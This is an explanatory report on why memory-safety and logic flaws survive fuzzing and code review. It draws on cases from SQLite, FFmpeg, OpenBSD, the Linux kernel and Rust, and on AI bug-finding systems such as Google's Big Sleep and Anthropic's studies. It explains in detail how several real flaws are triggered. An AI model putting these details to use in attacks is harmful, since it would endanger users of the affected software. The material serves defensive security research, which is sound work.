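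The search produced 22 test cases that crashed SQLite. The causes included pointers to no valid location, pointers the program had never set, and faulty checks on memory bounds. In a message that Walton (2015) quotes on a security mailing list, Zalewski said he had also sent the developers some 50 to 60 failed assertions. He thought most of these probably had no bearing on security, though checking each one would have been painful. The 22 crashes were real errors in a program whose tests already ran every branch of its core, but they were not necessarily vulnerabilities, since a crash may only stop the program.

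AFL succeeded in the core by using coverage to collect thousands of varied queries, from which it made further variants. It could not have succeeded by reaching untested branches, because the developers had already tested every branch there.

Zalewski reported that SQLite's developers responded quickly, even at weekends. Loden (2015) pointed out on the same mailing list that they had also begun changing SQLite to help AFL find more bugs.

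### Fuzzing around the clock

Böck and Zalewski each ran a fuzzer on one program, on their own initiative. Google started OSS-Fuzz in 2016 to make such searches routine, citing Heartbleed as the reason. Google says fuzzing could have caught the flaw, but few developers used it, and setting it up took a lot of manual work. *Announcing OSS-Fuzz* (2016) adds that experienced developers find errors of this kind very hard to spot in routine code audits.

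Under OSS-Fuzz, a project supplies its harnesses and Google supplies the computers. The service runs several fuzzers with sanitizers, reports failures privately to the developers, and checks that their fixes work. It had an early success with FreeType, a library that displays text on more than a billion devices. A few hours after a developer changed the code, the fuzzer found that the new version read two bytes past the end of a block of memory. The developer fixed it and OSS-Fuzz confirmed the fix, all within a day.

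At its launch, the service ran about four trillion test cases a week. Five months later it ran 10 trillion a day, covered 47 projects, and had found more than 1,000 bugs, 264 of them potential vulnerabilities. Eight of those were in SQLite, which Zalewski had searched two years earlier. By September 2022, OSS-Fuzz checked 700 projects and had helped fix more than 8,000 vulnerabilities and 26,000 other bugs. Google's official total of vulnerabilities had passed 13,000 by May 2025. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* gives a figure of more than 1,300 projects. Google (2024) has also begun using language models to write harnesses.

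Between the 2022 and 2025 counts, OSS-Fuzz added roughly 150 vulnerabilities a month, so it was still productive more than eight years after its launch. But these totals are a poor measure of what reviewers had overlooked for years. They combine old flaws with new ones, such as the FreeType flaw that was only a few hours old, and they also grow as more projects join with code that nobody had fuzzed before.

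Google runs a similar service, syzbot, for the Linux kernel, the part of the operating system that controls memory and hardware for every other program. According to Google's *syzbot* page, it continuously fuzzes the kernel's main branches and emails its findings to the developers. Its inputs are mostly sequences of system calls, the requests that programs make to the kernel, such as opening a file and then reading from it. The order matters because one call can leave the kernel in a state that makes a later call fail. *Beyond Crash-to-Patch* (2026) reports that syzbot has over 7,000 fixed bugs on record.

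*SoK: From Crash to Patch* (Bai, She and colleagues, 2026) examined 6,946 of these fixed bugs, and its findings help explain why people reading the code missed them. The kernel has more than 30 million lines, and much of it depends on conventions that aren't stated in any test, such as the order in which different parts must lock shared data. In 10.9 per cent of cases, developers fixed the bug by changing code that controls such locks or the order of memory operations. Such bugs can depend on the exact timing of two tasks running at once. A reader has to imagine that timing, and even syzbot often cannot repeat it. For 44.7 per cent of timing-related bugs, syzbot had no input that reliably reproduced the failure, compared with 22.4 per cent of the others.

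A fuzzer's report can also make a flaw look harmless. About a quarter of the reports showed only a mild symptom, such as a warning or a stall, but in 10.8 per cent of those cases the fix changed code relevant to memory safety. One warning came from netlink, the part of the kernel that exchanges messages with ordinary programs. The code checked that an address lay within the limits of a message but used the limits of the wrong message, so a reviewer looking for a missing check would have found the check in place.

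In other cases the faulty code was far from the crash. For 10.3 per cent of the bugs, the fix was in a different directory from the code that failed. In one case, the kernel crashed while reading the options for attaching a disk. The cause was in the code that coordinates its security modules, where two modules gave different meanings to the same returned value. A reviewer would have had to compare the conventions of both modules to find the bug by reading, and nothing in the code that crashed pointed to either.

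## Why do some flaws survive years of fuzzing?

In December 2024, a researcher at GitHub Security Lab found 29 new vulnerabilities in GStreamer, a library that plays media files on many Linux desktops. OSS-Fuzz had been fuzzing GStreamer for seven years. On Ubuntu, the library even runs when a user opens a folder and the system draws thumbnails of the videos inside.

A fuzzing campaign can miss a flaw because the harness never calls the faulty code, or because coverage doesn't guide the fuzzer toward inputs that would make that code fail. The failure may need a structured input or a series of events that random changes almost never produce. Even when a flaw takes effect, the program may keep running normally. Adding computing time helps little with these problems, because each new flaw tends to take more of it to find than the last.

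### Code that the harness never reaches

GitHub traces GStreamer's problem to its harnesses. The project had only two, and they ran about 19 per cent of its code, so seven years of fuzzing could not find flaws in the other 81 per cent. By comparison, OpenSSL has 139 harnesses, and those for bzip2, a compression library, run 93 per cent of that library's code. GitHub also blames false confidence. Developers who are not security experts may enrol a project in OSS-Fuzz and then forget about it. Some enrolled projects fail to build, so the service doesn't fuzz them.

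The same problem can occur in a project with a respectable coverage figure. Poppler, Ubuntu's default library for displaying PDF files, has 16 harnesses that run about 60 per cent of its code. But Evince, the document viewer that used Poppler, also came with DjVuLibre, a library for an older format of scanned documents. The OSS-Fuzz build left out DjVuLibre, although millions of systems had it installed by default. GitHub's researcher found a critical vulnerability in DjVuLibre, and a colleague then showed that an attacker could use it to take over a computer if its user opened one malicious file.

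Exiv2, which reads and writes the descriptive data stored in image files, had a different gap in its testing. OSS-Fuzz had found several vulnerabilities in it over more than three years, but outside researchers still reported new ones in 2025. Testers of media software concentrate on the code that reads files, the obvious way in for an attacker, and pay less attention to the code that writes them, even though a website that converts uploaded photos runs both.

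GitHub's researcher aims for more than 90 per cent coverage before trying anything more elaborate. Reaching it usually means writing more harnesses, which requires someone who understands the code well. Doing this across all of OSS-Fuzz takes a lot of expert work, and Google has given part of it to language models. Its system drafts a harness for code that the existing ones miss and corrects the draft if it does not compile. In November 2024, Google credited these harnesses with finding 26 new vulnerabilities, including one in OpenSSL that was about twenty years old. Google believed the existing human-written harnesses could not have found it.

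The OpenSSL flaw shows that even a project with many harnesses can have code that none of them test. The language model wrote the harness, and an ordinary fuzzer then found the flaw.

### Code that runs without failing

GitHub gives an invented example of a flaw that full coverage misses. A web server computes a size with a line like this:

```c
size = content_length / (4312 - padding);
```

If the client sets the padding to exactly 4,312, the server divides by zero and crashes. In GitHub's test, the fuzzer ran the function 1,910 times without hitting that value. The line that does the division contains no branch, so the fuzzer records the same coverage for a padding of 4,311 as for 7, and does not keep 4,311 for being closer to the value that causes the crash.

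The 16-year-old flaw that Anthropic's agent found in FFmpeg is a real case of this. It was in the decoder for H.264, a common video format. The format divides each frame into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels, called macroblocks, and groups these into slices. When the decoder smooths the edges of a macroblock, it sometimes needs pixels from the neighbouring one, but only if both belong to the same slice. FFmpeg therefore keeps a table of which slice owns each position. Much simplified, the code works like this:

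```c
uint16 owner[POSITIONS];     /* slice that owns each position  */
int    slice;                /* number of the current slice    */

fill(owner, 65535);          /* 65535 means "no slice yet"     */
...
if (owner[left] == slice)    /* left neighbour in same slice?  */
    use_pixels(left);
```

Each entry in the table has 16 bits and can hold numbers from 0 to 65,535. The slice counter has 32 bits and no other upper limit. The programmer filled the table with the value −1, a standard idiom in C, which sets every bit, so each entry starts with 65,535 as a marker. At the left edge of the picture there is no left neighbour, and the entry for that position still holds the marker. Ordinary video has only a few slices per frame, so the slice number never equals the marker and the decoder correctly ignores the neighbour.

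A frame with 65,536 slices, numbered from 0, has a slice numbered 65,535. When the decoder reaches that slice, the comparison is true at the edge of the picture, so the decoder treats the missing neighbour as real and writes outside its memory.

According to Carlini and colleagues, the marker dates from the 2003 commit that introduced the H.264 code, and a 2010 rewrite made it dangerous. Every fuzzer and reviewer since then had missed the flaw. The researchers do not rate it as critical, since it lets an attacker write only a few bytes and would be hard to exploit. A reviewer could easily approve each part of the code, because the flaw is visible only to someone who considers the table's width, the counter's width, the marker's value and the lack of a limit on slices together.

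Automated tests had run the faulty line five million times, according to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of a programme that gives defenders early access to its models. Those runs were weak evidence that the line was safe, because they mostly repeated the same comparison with small slice numbers.

AFL counts how often each jump occurs, but it sorts these counts into groups, the top three of which are 16–31, 32–127, and 128 or more. An input that raises the slice count from 20 to 40 enters a new group, so AFL keeps it. AFL also keeps the first input to reach 128. After that, a higher count is no longer a reason to keep an input, even if it has 1,000 or 60,000 slices. AFL also stores each count in a single byte, which starts again from zero after 255, so larger counts can only fall into groups that smaller ones have already reached.

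AFL's feedback shows no progress as the number of slices rises 512-fold, from 128 to 65,536. This is an inference from how AFL counts, since Carlini and colleagues do not analyse why each fuzzer failed. AFL also shortens inputs, which probably makes the flaw even harder to find. If a file with 5,000 slices produces the same record as one with 200, AFL will tend to cut the extra slices.

Some fuzzers also use feedback from the values in a program. AFL++ has a mode called CmpLog that records the values a program compares and tries them in the input. In FFmpeg, it could record 65,535 but couldn't set the slice number by putting that value in the file, because the decoder gets the slice number by counting slices. GitHub's researcher built another tool, which divides the possible values of a chosen variable into ranges and treats each new range as new coverage. Applied to the slice counter, it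 would count reaching 1,000 slices, then 10,000, as progress. But watching every variable would produce far too many ranges, so a person has to pick the few that matter, and someone who picked the slice counter would already half suspect the flaw.

Other flaws appear only when a counter reaches an even higher value. A flaw in libxml2, a library for reading structured text files, needs an input of more than two gigabytes, but AFL's limit is one megabyte. In Poppler, GitHub's Kevin Backhouse found a 32-bit counter of references to an object that would return to zero after about 4.3 billion increases, so the program could free memory it was still using. His demonstration took 12 hours to run, while fuzzers commonly stop each run after 1 to 10 milliseconds. GitHub says mainstream fuzzers cannot currently find flaws like these, and recommends static analysis, symbolic methods or reading the code.

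### Inputs with structure and history

Many programs reject an input unless its parts agree. Sheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) name three such barriers in *FuzzingBrain V2*: magic numbers, checksums and multi-stage handshakes. A magic number is a fixed value that identifies a file type, like the word FUZZ in the earlier example, and a seed file or dictionary can supply it. A checksum is a number computed from the rest of the file so that a program can detect damage. When a fuzzer changes one byte, the stored checksum no longer matches and the program discards the file. A dictionary can't help, because the correct checksum changes with every mutation. GitHub advises testers to remove the check from the copy they fuzz.

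They can't remove a handshake so easily, because a program's response to one message depends on the messages before it. Coverage feedback records this history poorly. GitHub describes a program that passes data through several plugins, each of which changes shared variables. One order of plugins might leave the program in a dangerous state. But if earlier runs have already taken every individual jump, the new order may add nothing to the fuzzer's record, and the fuzzer discards the input. AFL++ can distinguish more orders by recording the last few locations along with each jump. However, this creates so many combinations that GitHub considers 60 per cent coverage by this measure very good.

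Triggering the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD took both an odd value and the right earlier packets. The flaw was in the code for TCP, the protocol that delivers most internet traffic complete and in order. A receiver can tell the sender which stretches of data have arrived, and OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps between them, which it calls holes. If the sender has sent bytes 1 to 20 and the receiver has confirmed bytes 1 to 10 and 15 to 20, the list contains one hole, bytes 11 to 14.

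OpenBSD deletes any hole that a new confirmation fills. If the confirmed stretch starts beyond the highest byte confirmed so far, OpenBSD adds a new hole to the end of the list. The code failed if one confirmation deleted the only hole and added another, because the list had nothing left to attach the new hole to. To do both in the example, the confirmed stretch would have to start at or before byte 11 and also after byte 20.

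TCP numbers its bytes with 32-bit numbers, which start again from zero after about 4.3 billion. OpenBSD compared two of these numbers by subtracting one from the other, which works only while they are within about two billion of each other. It checked that the end of a confirmed stretch of bytes was in the expected range but did not check the start. A start far enough outside the range made both comparisons true, which a reviewer could reasonably dismiss as impossible, and the machine crashed.

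A fuzzer could produce such a number, since flipping the top bit of a 32-bit number changes it by about two billion. But it would have to do so during a live connection with exactly one hole in the list. It would also get little feedback, because the missing check is usually harmless by itself and a confirmation with a wrong start has the same effect as a normal one. It is unclear how much anyone had fuzzed this code, so the case is better evidence that the flaw is hard to reach by fuzzing than that fuzzers failed to find it. Even people who know a flaw exists may not reach it by mutating inputs. Google's team failed when it tried to use fuzzing to find the SQLite flaw that Big Sleep had already found.

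Language models can help with structure because they can work out from the code what an input should look like. In Sheng and colleagues' system, agents read the code, describe each suspicious spot and the conditions for reaching it, and try to write inputs that meet those conditions. Fuzzers then mutate these inputs. The system found 29 zero-days in 12 open-source projects, all of which the developers confirmed and fixed.

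To avoid false reports, Sheng and colleagues count a flaw as a vulnerability only if an input makes the program crash at the same place every time under a sanitizer. This definition would exclude the flaw that made a server give users other people's notes, because it didn't cause a crash.

### Flaws that crash nothing

*No Room for Bugs* (Hellerstein, 2026) distinguishes rules that every program should follow, such as memory safety, from rules specific to one program, such as "every voter can only vote once". To check a program-specific rule, a tester has to know that it exists and find a way to detect when the program breaks it.

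Even a simple library can return a wrong answer without any visible failure. *Finding Bugs* (matklad, 2026) discusses a flaw in Rust's library for regular expressions, which are patterns for searching text. The pattern `.abb|b` matches either any character followed by "abb" or a single "b". Given the text "zabb", the library should have returned all four letters but returned only "b". Another programmer's fuzzer had missed the flaw because it had no oracle, a way to check whether an answer is correct.

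As a remedy, matklad recommends checking the program against a known right answer, for example by writing a second implementation that is slow but simple and checking that the two agree. matklad's own small fuzzer found the flaw, after first finding a different one in the same version of the program. matklad calls this very weak evidence, because matklad knew what to look for.

Differential testing compares the outputs of programs that should agree. SQLite's developers do this by sending the same queries to SQLite and four other databases. The method works well when several programs follow the same specification, but it misses any mistake they all share, and most programs have no equivalent to compare against.

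Another approach is to compare a program with itself. SQLancer, a free tool for testing databases, automates the three-query check described earlier. It can also pick one row, generate a condition that is true for that row, and check that a query with that condition returns the row. SQLancer has found wrong results in SQLite and several other databases.

Programs that detect errors in other programs are harder to test, because their worst mistake is to report nothing. *Looking for Missed Alarm Bugs in a Formal Verification Tool* addresses this problem in Alive2, which compiler engineers use to check that a rewritten function still behaves like the original. False alarms are easy to investigate because Alive2 prints them. To find missed alarms, Regehr and Livinskii generated random functions, altered each slightly, ran both versions, and kept only the pairs whose results differed. If Alive2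 approved one of those pairs, it had missed an error.

With an oracle like this, a fuzzer can find logic bugs too. Google (2017) reported that OSS-Fuzz had found that OpenSSL's arithmetic code mishandled a carry from one part of a large number to the next. But someone has to build each oracle. Drescher's (2026) talk *How To Fuzz for Logic Bugs?* is entirely about building them for one rule, the separation that browsers keep between websites. *DeepTest* (2026), a Microsoft Research project, points out that a good oracle used to require people to write specifications in a formal notation.

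Language models can now propose some of the rules. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025), Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues built an agent that uses function names, comments and documentation to infer what a Python function should always do, such as return a list of the same length as its input. The agent then writes a test that tries many generated inputs in search of a counterexample. It found bugs in NumPy and other widely used packages for numerical work, but it can still misread the programmer's intention and write a test that fails on correct code.

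### Anthropic's study of logic bugs

Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), published in December, compares four ways of using language models to find logic bugs:

- **Agentic code review.** The model reads the source code and looks for places where it breaks its own rules.
- **Informal correctness proofs.** The model tries to argue step by step that the code obeys a rule, and a step that fails points to a possible bug.
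- **Assisted fuzzing.** The model adds checks to the program, so that a fuzzer can detect a broken rule.
- **Symbolic execution.** A tool treats the input as an unknown, as in algebra, and works out which values would break a given condition. The model directs the tool.

The proofs in this study are informal because no program checks them. Two months earlier, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. That work also exposed bugs that had gone undetected for years, but it required a precise statement of each property.

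For the comparison, the researchers collected 21 logic bugs that developers had disclosed and fixed between 2016 and 2026. *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) lists nine from SQLite, eight from image-png, a library for reading and writing PNG images, and four from the compression libraries zstd and Brotli. The model received the faulty version of the code and could submit up to 1,000 inputs per attempt, with three attempts per bug for each method. A bug counted as found if an input gave different results in the faulty and fixed versions. This form of differential testing was possible only because the fixes already existed.

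In one set of trials the model had to work out for itself which rule the code might break. In the other, the researchers told it the rule. All the trials in this table used Anthropic's Mythos 5 model:

| Method | Bugs found without the rule | Bugs found with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 of 21 | 13 of 21 |
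| Assisted fuzzing | 0 of 21 | 1 of 21 |

For the two methods based on reading, success depended mostly on knowing the rule. The gap between results with and without the rule probably exaggerates how much a written specification would help in practice, because the researchers supplied the one rule they knew the code had broken, whereas a real specification also contains many rules that the code obeys. The model found the 13 bugs listed for symbolic execution by reading the source code, and the symbolic tool confirmed only two of them.

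Fuzzing found just one bug even when the rule to check was known, so a missing oracle cannot have been the only obstacle. The fuzzer also had to produce an input that broke the rule. Some of the bugs may have been especially hard for fuzzers, because SQLite's developers fuzz it constantly and have presumably fixed most of the bugs fuzzing can find.

Newer models did much better at code review without the rule. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug, Opus 4.5 found five and Mythos 5.2 found 15. Antipov (2026), in *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы*, reports that Opus 5.5 found 13. The newer models may have improved partly because they remembered the bugs. All 21 were public, and when the researchers asked about them without showing any code, the newer models recalled some.

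Memory can't explain the unknown bugs found in the same trials. While searching the old versions, the models found 316 bugs outside the test set. Developers already knew about or had fixed 189 of them, and Anthropic is reporting the other 127.

The researchers then searched current software and found flaws in four important systems. In macOS, code review revealed a vulnerability in a helper program for Finder, the Mac's file manager. The helper runs with full system privileges, and any local user could have gained those privileges by making it change the ownership of system files. Every memory access was valid, so Apple's hardware protections against memory-safety errors would not have stopped an attack. Code review also revealed a vulnerability in Caliptra, an open-source security component for chips, that let an attacker swap the firmware after the chip had checked it but before the chip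 loaded it. Apple and Caliptra's developers have fixed these flaws.

Informal proofs revealed more than 100 errors in the Linux kernel's eBPF verifier. eBPF lets users run small programs inside the kernel, and the verifier is supposed to reject any that could access memory unsafely. As with Alive2, its dangerous mistakes are silent, because it simply accepts a program it should have rejected. In one error, present since 2020, the verifier relied on a certain pointer (a memory address) never being zero, but wrongly applied this to a comparison of only 32 bits. A 64-bit address can have all zeros in its lower half without being zero, so the verifier could rule out a case that could happen and miss an unsafe read there. A local user could exploit the error to gain higher privileges. Kernel developers have been releasing fixes for the reported errors in recent months.

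The fourth target was the compiler for Rust, a language whose main guarantee is that ordinary code cannot access invalid memory. The researchers asked the model to prove this guarantee, and it produced several dozen counterexamples. One is a five-line program that compiles even though it reads memory after freeing it. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Rust developers traced the compiler bug to a change in April 2019 and that it was still open on 3 December 2026. Anthropic describes the Rust findings as bugs rather than vulnerabilities in the usual sense, though they could let memory-safety errors into programs that look safe.

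Informal proofs did best in the trials when the rule to prove was already well known, as it was for both the Rust compiler and the eBPF verifier. Somebody still had to check the results. Nicholas Carlini, one of the researchers, is not a Rust expert, so he asked developers who knew the language to verify the five-line program before he reported it. He is holding back other candidates until someone can check them, to avoid flooding the Rust project with poor reports.

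## How did Google's Big Sleep find a flaw in SQLite?

Big Sleep began as Project Naptime, an experiment by Google's Project Zero team, which searches widely used software for zero-days. The team does much of its work by reading source code and working out how finished programs behave. In mid-2023 it started building a framework that would let a language model work in a similar way, hoping to find vulnerabilities that fuzzers cannot. The name Naptime was a joke about researchers napping while the model did their jobs.

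### Project Naptime

In 2024 Meta published CyberSecEval 2, a set of tests that includes small artificial C++ programs with memory-safety errors. Meta's researchers gave each model the full source code of a program and asked for one input that would trigger the error. The models could not run the program or write out their reasoning, and none did well. Glazunov and Brand (2024), two members of Project Zero, thought these restrictions made the task unrealistically difficult, because a human researcher makes a guess, tests it and corrects it.

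In one of these tests, for example, the program reads a four-byte number, then a second four-byte number that gives the length of a text, and then the text. It copies the text into a space of 32 characters without checking that it fits. GPT-4 answered with four Bs and a row of As. It had apparently spotted the unchecked copy but overlooked that the program would read the first four As as the length. As a number, they come to about 1.1 billion, so the program rejects the input when it does not find a text that long. Anyone who could run the program would have noticed the mistake at once.

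Naptime gives the model the tools to do so. It can use a code browser to look up any function or variable and list the places that use it. It can run short Python scripts, for example to turn a length into the right four bytes. A debugger runs the program on a chosen input, pauses it at a chosen line and displays the values there. The researchers compile the program with Address Sanitizer, so a memory-safety error stops it. The model uses a reporting tool to declare success or give up. If it declares success, a separate controller checks that the program crashes.

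Because this check is automatic, a wrong guess wastes only computing time, so the researchers could let the model try the same task many times. They had hoped the model would consider several possible flaws in one attempt, but it did this very inefficiently. They therefore started each attempt afresh and limited it to 16 steps.

GPT-4 Turbo's average scores, where 1 is full marks, help to separate the effect of the tools from the effect of extra attempts:

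| Method | Attempts | Buffer overflow tests | Memory corruption tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's prompt | 1 | 0.02 | 0.26 |
| Meta's prompt | 20 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Naptime | 1 | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Naptime | 20 | 1.00 | 0.55 |

In the buffer overflow tests, the model has to write past the end of an array to make the program print a score it could not normally reach. One attempt with the tools did far better than 20 without them. In the memory corruption tests, where the model only has to cause a crash, the tools made little difference to a single attempt and helped mainly when the model had many attempts.

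The memory corruption scores come from a version of the tests that Glazunov and Brand corrected. In the original, many of the programs crashed on any character they could not decode, which gave the models a much easier solution than Meta intended. Without this shortcut, GPT-4 Turbo's best score with Naptime fell from 0.76 to 0.55.

Even the corrected tests are much easier than real research. Each program is short and certain to contain a flaw, and the input always arrives the same way. Glazunov and Brand pointed out that much of a security researcher's work is deciding where to look in a large system and what an attacker could control there. They thought models would have to improve substantially before they could affect the team's daily work.

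### Starting from a recent change

By autumn 2024, Naptime had become Big Sleep, a joint project of Project Zero and Google DeepMind. To decide where to look, its developers used variant analysis, which means starting from a known flaw and searching for similar ones. For example, if the echo server's developers added the missing length check, a researcher would then look for other functions that use a length from outside without checking it.

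Attackers also keep exploiting variants of vulnerabilities that developers have already fixed, according to Google Project Zero, so fuzzing is evidently not catching these variants. The team also expected language models to be better suited to looking for variants than to an open-ended search, because the model starts with a specific and plausible theory.

The team chose SQLite for its first large trial on real software, partly because Team Atlanta, a group in a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, had found a less serious flaw there earlier that year. The researchers collected recent changes to SQLite's code and removed those that were trivial or affected only documentation. They then gave the agent a change and the developer's description of it, and asked it to search the current code for related problems that might remain.

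Big Sleep used a looser form of variant analysis, in which the starting change did not have to be a security fix. The change that led Big Sleep to the flaw improved how SQLite plans certain queries.

### The successful run

The agent in this run used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and started from a seed commit, a large change that concerned virtual tables. A virtual table can be queried like any other table, but code produces its rows on demand. The change corrected how SQLite tracks a condition shared by several alternatives when a query joins them with OR.

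The agent summarized the change reasonably well and guessed that SQLite might still mishandle some conditions in two of the functions involved. After reading more of the code, it tried to test this idea by modifying a test case that SQLite's developers had included in the change. The program stopped with an error because the test needed an extension called tcl, which was missing from the agent's copy of SQLite.

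The agent worked out the cause from the message and decided to use a built-in virtual table. It searched the source code for places where SQLite registers such tables, found several and picked `generate_series`, which produces a sequence of numbers, such as 1 to 10.

At this stage the agent still had only a vague idea of the error it was trying to cause. A few steps later it had a query that reached one of the two functions it suspected. That function passed the query's conditions to `generate_series`, whose code mishandled one of them, and the program crashed on a failed assertion. The flaw was in a function the agent had not originally suspected, and it was only loosely related to the seed commit. Project Zero's researchers say people also often find one bug while studying another.

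The agent explained the flaw much better after the crash than before. It identified the value that had broken the assertion, worked out which other values would break it, and wrote a one-line query to produce one of them. The query crashed the program as predicted. The explanation swapped the numbers of two columns that weren't involved in the crash, but the team considered the final summary almost good enough to send to SQLite's developers.

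The model's training clearly helped. In some runs it used `generate_series` immediately, without looking up which tables existed, and the researchers said it seemed to know more about SQLite than they did. The model may have learned how SQLite works from its training data, but that data can't have included a report of this flaw, because nobody had published one.

### A row identifier used as an array index

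When a query contains conditions, SQLite gives the virtual table a list of them, with the number of the column that each condition applies to. Three of the columns in `generate_series` hold the start of the sequence, the end and the step size, and have the numbers 1, 2 and 3. The function with the flaw goes through the list and notes which condition applies to which column. Much simplified, it works like this:

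```c
int found[7];                       /* where each condition is   */

for (i = 0; i < count; i++) {
    col = condition[i].column - 1;  /* start 0, end 1, step 2    */
    assert(col >= 0 && col <= 2);
    ...
    found[col] = i;                 /* note the condition        */
}
```

A query can also select a row by its row identifier, a number that SQLite uses to tell rows apart. The row identifier is not one of the table's own columns, so SQLite gives it the column number −1. The function subtracts 1 as usual, gets −2, and writes two places before the start of the array.

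The assertion catches this during testing, but SQLite's release builds leave assertions out. When Project Zero's researchers tried a build without the assertion, the function overwrote half of a pointer that it needed for the next condition on the list. It then followed the damaged pointer to the wrong part of memory. The team thought an attacker could probably exploit this.

A reviewer could easily miss the flaw because the function is correct for the three columns its author had in mind, and the assertion suggests that someone has already thought about the range of values. The special meaning of −1 appears in a comment elsewhere in the code, where SQLite defines the list of conditions. Every function that uses the list has to allow for −1, and this one did not. FFmpeg's 16-year-old flaw also involved −1 as a special value that later code treated as an ordinary one.

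SQLite's full branch coverage did not expose the flaw either, because it applies only to the core of the program and `generate_series` is an extension. Even tests that covered the faulty line could have missed the flaw, since an ordinary query with a condition on the start of the sequence runs that line without an error.

### Why fuzzers had missed it

The query that crashed SQLite was so short that Project Zero's researchers wondered why years of fuzzing had not produced it. They found that OSS-Fuzz's harness did not include `generate_series`, so it could not reach the flaw. A second harness included `generate_series`, but with an older version of the function that handled the row identifier correctly. A ready-made set-up also existed for fuzzing the same program the agent had used, but hardly anyone seemed to use it.

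The researchers then tried to find the flaw with AFL, following SQLite's documentation. They used a program that contained the faulty function and made sure AFL's starting inputs included the words `generate_series` and `rowid`. After 150 hours of processor time, AFL had not found the flaw. They made the task easier in several ways, such as by adding the necessary words to AFL's dictionary, but AFL still seemed able to find the flaw quickly only if it started from a query very close to the one that caused the crash.

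Google's researchers concluded that code coverage was a poor guide to this flaw. The fuzzer AFL would have kept a query that used `generate_series` and another that selected a row by its identifier, because each ran new code. To trigger the crash, AFL had to combine the two in a single valid query, but it probably got little feedback that it was getting closer.

The experiment was small by SQLite's standards. At 1,000 runs a second, 150 hours come to 540 million runs, about as many as SQLite's own fuzzer does in a day. AFL is also poorly suited to SQL. It had done well in Zalewski's 2015 test, but SQLite's developers had since fixed the bugs it could find easily. The team thought a fuzzer designed for SQLite would probably have been at least as effective as Big Sleep at that time.

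Project Zero's experiment shows that the agent could find a flaw that the existing set-ups had missed and that AFL did not easily find even with help. It doesn't show whether the agent or a fuzzer finds more flaws for the same money, because Project Zero described one successful run and did not report how many others had failed or what they had cost.

The flaw was also recent. The team reported it in early October 2024, and SQLite's developers fixed it the same day, before it had appeared in an official release. Project Zero believed this was the first public case of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory-safety error in widely used software. But unlike the flaws in OpenBSD and FFmpeg, it had not survived years of expert attention. It mainly showed that SQLite's fuzzers did not cover all of the code its developers were changing.

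### A second flaw in SQLite

In July 2025, Google reported that Big Sleep had found another vulnerability in SQLite, this time in released versions. If a query contained more aggregate terms, such as sums and counts, than there were columns available, SQLite could read past the end of an array. The flaw, CVE-2025-6965, had a severity score of 7.2 out of 10, and the developers fixed it in version 3.50.2 at the end of June.

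Google's announcement, *A summer of security* (Walker, 2025), described the flaw as one that only attackers had known about and might soon have used. Walker, Google's president of global affairs, believed that no AI agent had directly stopped such an attack before. Google told The Hacker News that its analysts had found signs that attackers were preparing to use a zero-day but could not tell what the flaw was. The analysts passed their few clues to colleagues, who used Big Sleep to find it.

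If this account is right, the agent again had a lead on roughly where to look, this time from traces of an attack rather than from a code change. Google has not published enough to judge how much the lead helped. SecurityWeek's *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability* reported that the company refused to give technical details, so outsiders do not know what the clues were or how Google concluded that an attack was likely. SecurityWeek also found no public reports of attackers exploiting any SQLite flaw, although many attacks never become public.

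SQLite's developers confirmed the flaw and fixed it. Their advisory lists every version before 3.50.2 as affected, which suggests that the flaw had been there for some time. It therefore shows more convincingly than the first flaw did that SQLite's tests and fuzzers had missed something in the code people were using. The evidence that Big Sleep prevented an attack is much weaker, because it depends entirely on Google's own account.

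### What Big Sleep has found since

Big Sleep soon found flaws in other software. On 4 August 2025, according to Dataconomy (2025), Google's vice president of security, Heather Adkins, announced that the company had reported its first 20 vulnerabilities from the system. Most were in FFmpeg and the image-editing software ImageMagick. iTnews' *Google publishes 20 new vulnerabilities found by its Big Sleep AI* adds that others were in Redis, a widely used database, and in a small JavaScript engine. The potential impact of the 20 flaws ranged from low to high. Google listed them on a public tracker but withheld the details until developers had fixed the flaws.

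Apple has also credited Big Sleep with finding several flaws in WebKit, Safari's browser engine, according to BTW Media. The flaws, listed in Apple's security notes for the November 2025 release of Safari 26.1, included crashes and memory corruption.

By October 2026, Google had reported 87 flaws on the tracker, and developers had fixed 82 of them, or 94 per cent, according to Lbath and colleagues. Developers fixed a similar share of Project Zero's own reports from 2019 to 2021, before it used language models (351 of 376). Developers rarely fix flaws they don't think are real, so the high share suggests that most of Big Sleep's reports were correct and useful. It doesn't measure how many flaws the agent missed in the same programs. Big Sleep's total is also small compared with that of OSS-Fuzz, which covers far more projects.

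Google now also uses Big Sleep to check new code before release, which is when it caught the first SQLite flaw. In 2025, the agent found bugs in Chrome's JavaScript engine and graphics code. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) reports that Big Sleep and CodeMender, an agent that repairs security flaws, now run every 24 hours on all changes to the browser. In May 2026, these runs stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities from reaching users, including at least one critical vulnerability. Google does not say how many of them Big Sleep found.

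Another reason for Chrome's security team to check every change is that a small edit can make safe code elsewhere in the program vulnerable. A reviewer who reads only the changed lines is unlikely to notice this, so the team uses language models to analyze how a change affects the rest of the program.

The team has also built a separate agent system to search Chrome's existing code. It includes all the browser's earlier CVEs and its complete change history, the kind of material that variant analysis starts from. The team runs the models over the same code several times, because a model can miss a flaw in one run and find it in the next.

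Chrome's developers still use their fuzzers. Google says fuzzers remain especially good at finding bugs that involve distant parts of the code or need an unlikely combination of operations.

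## What did the DARPA AI Cyber Challenge show?

DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, the US government's health research agency. The organisers planted flaws in real software, so they could work out what share of those flaws the competing systems found. Google can count the flaws that Big Sleep has found in a program but not the ones it has missed, because nobody knows how many the program contains.

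### How the competition worked

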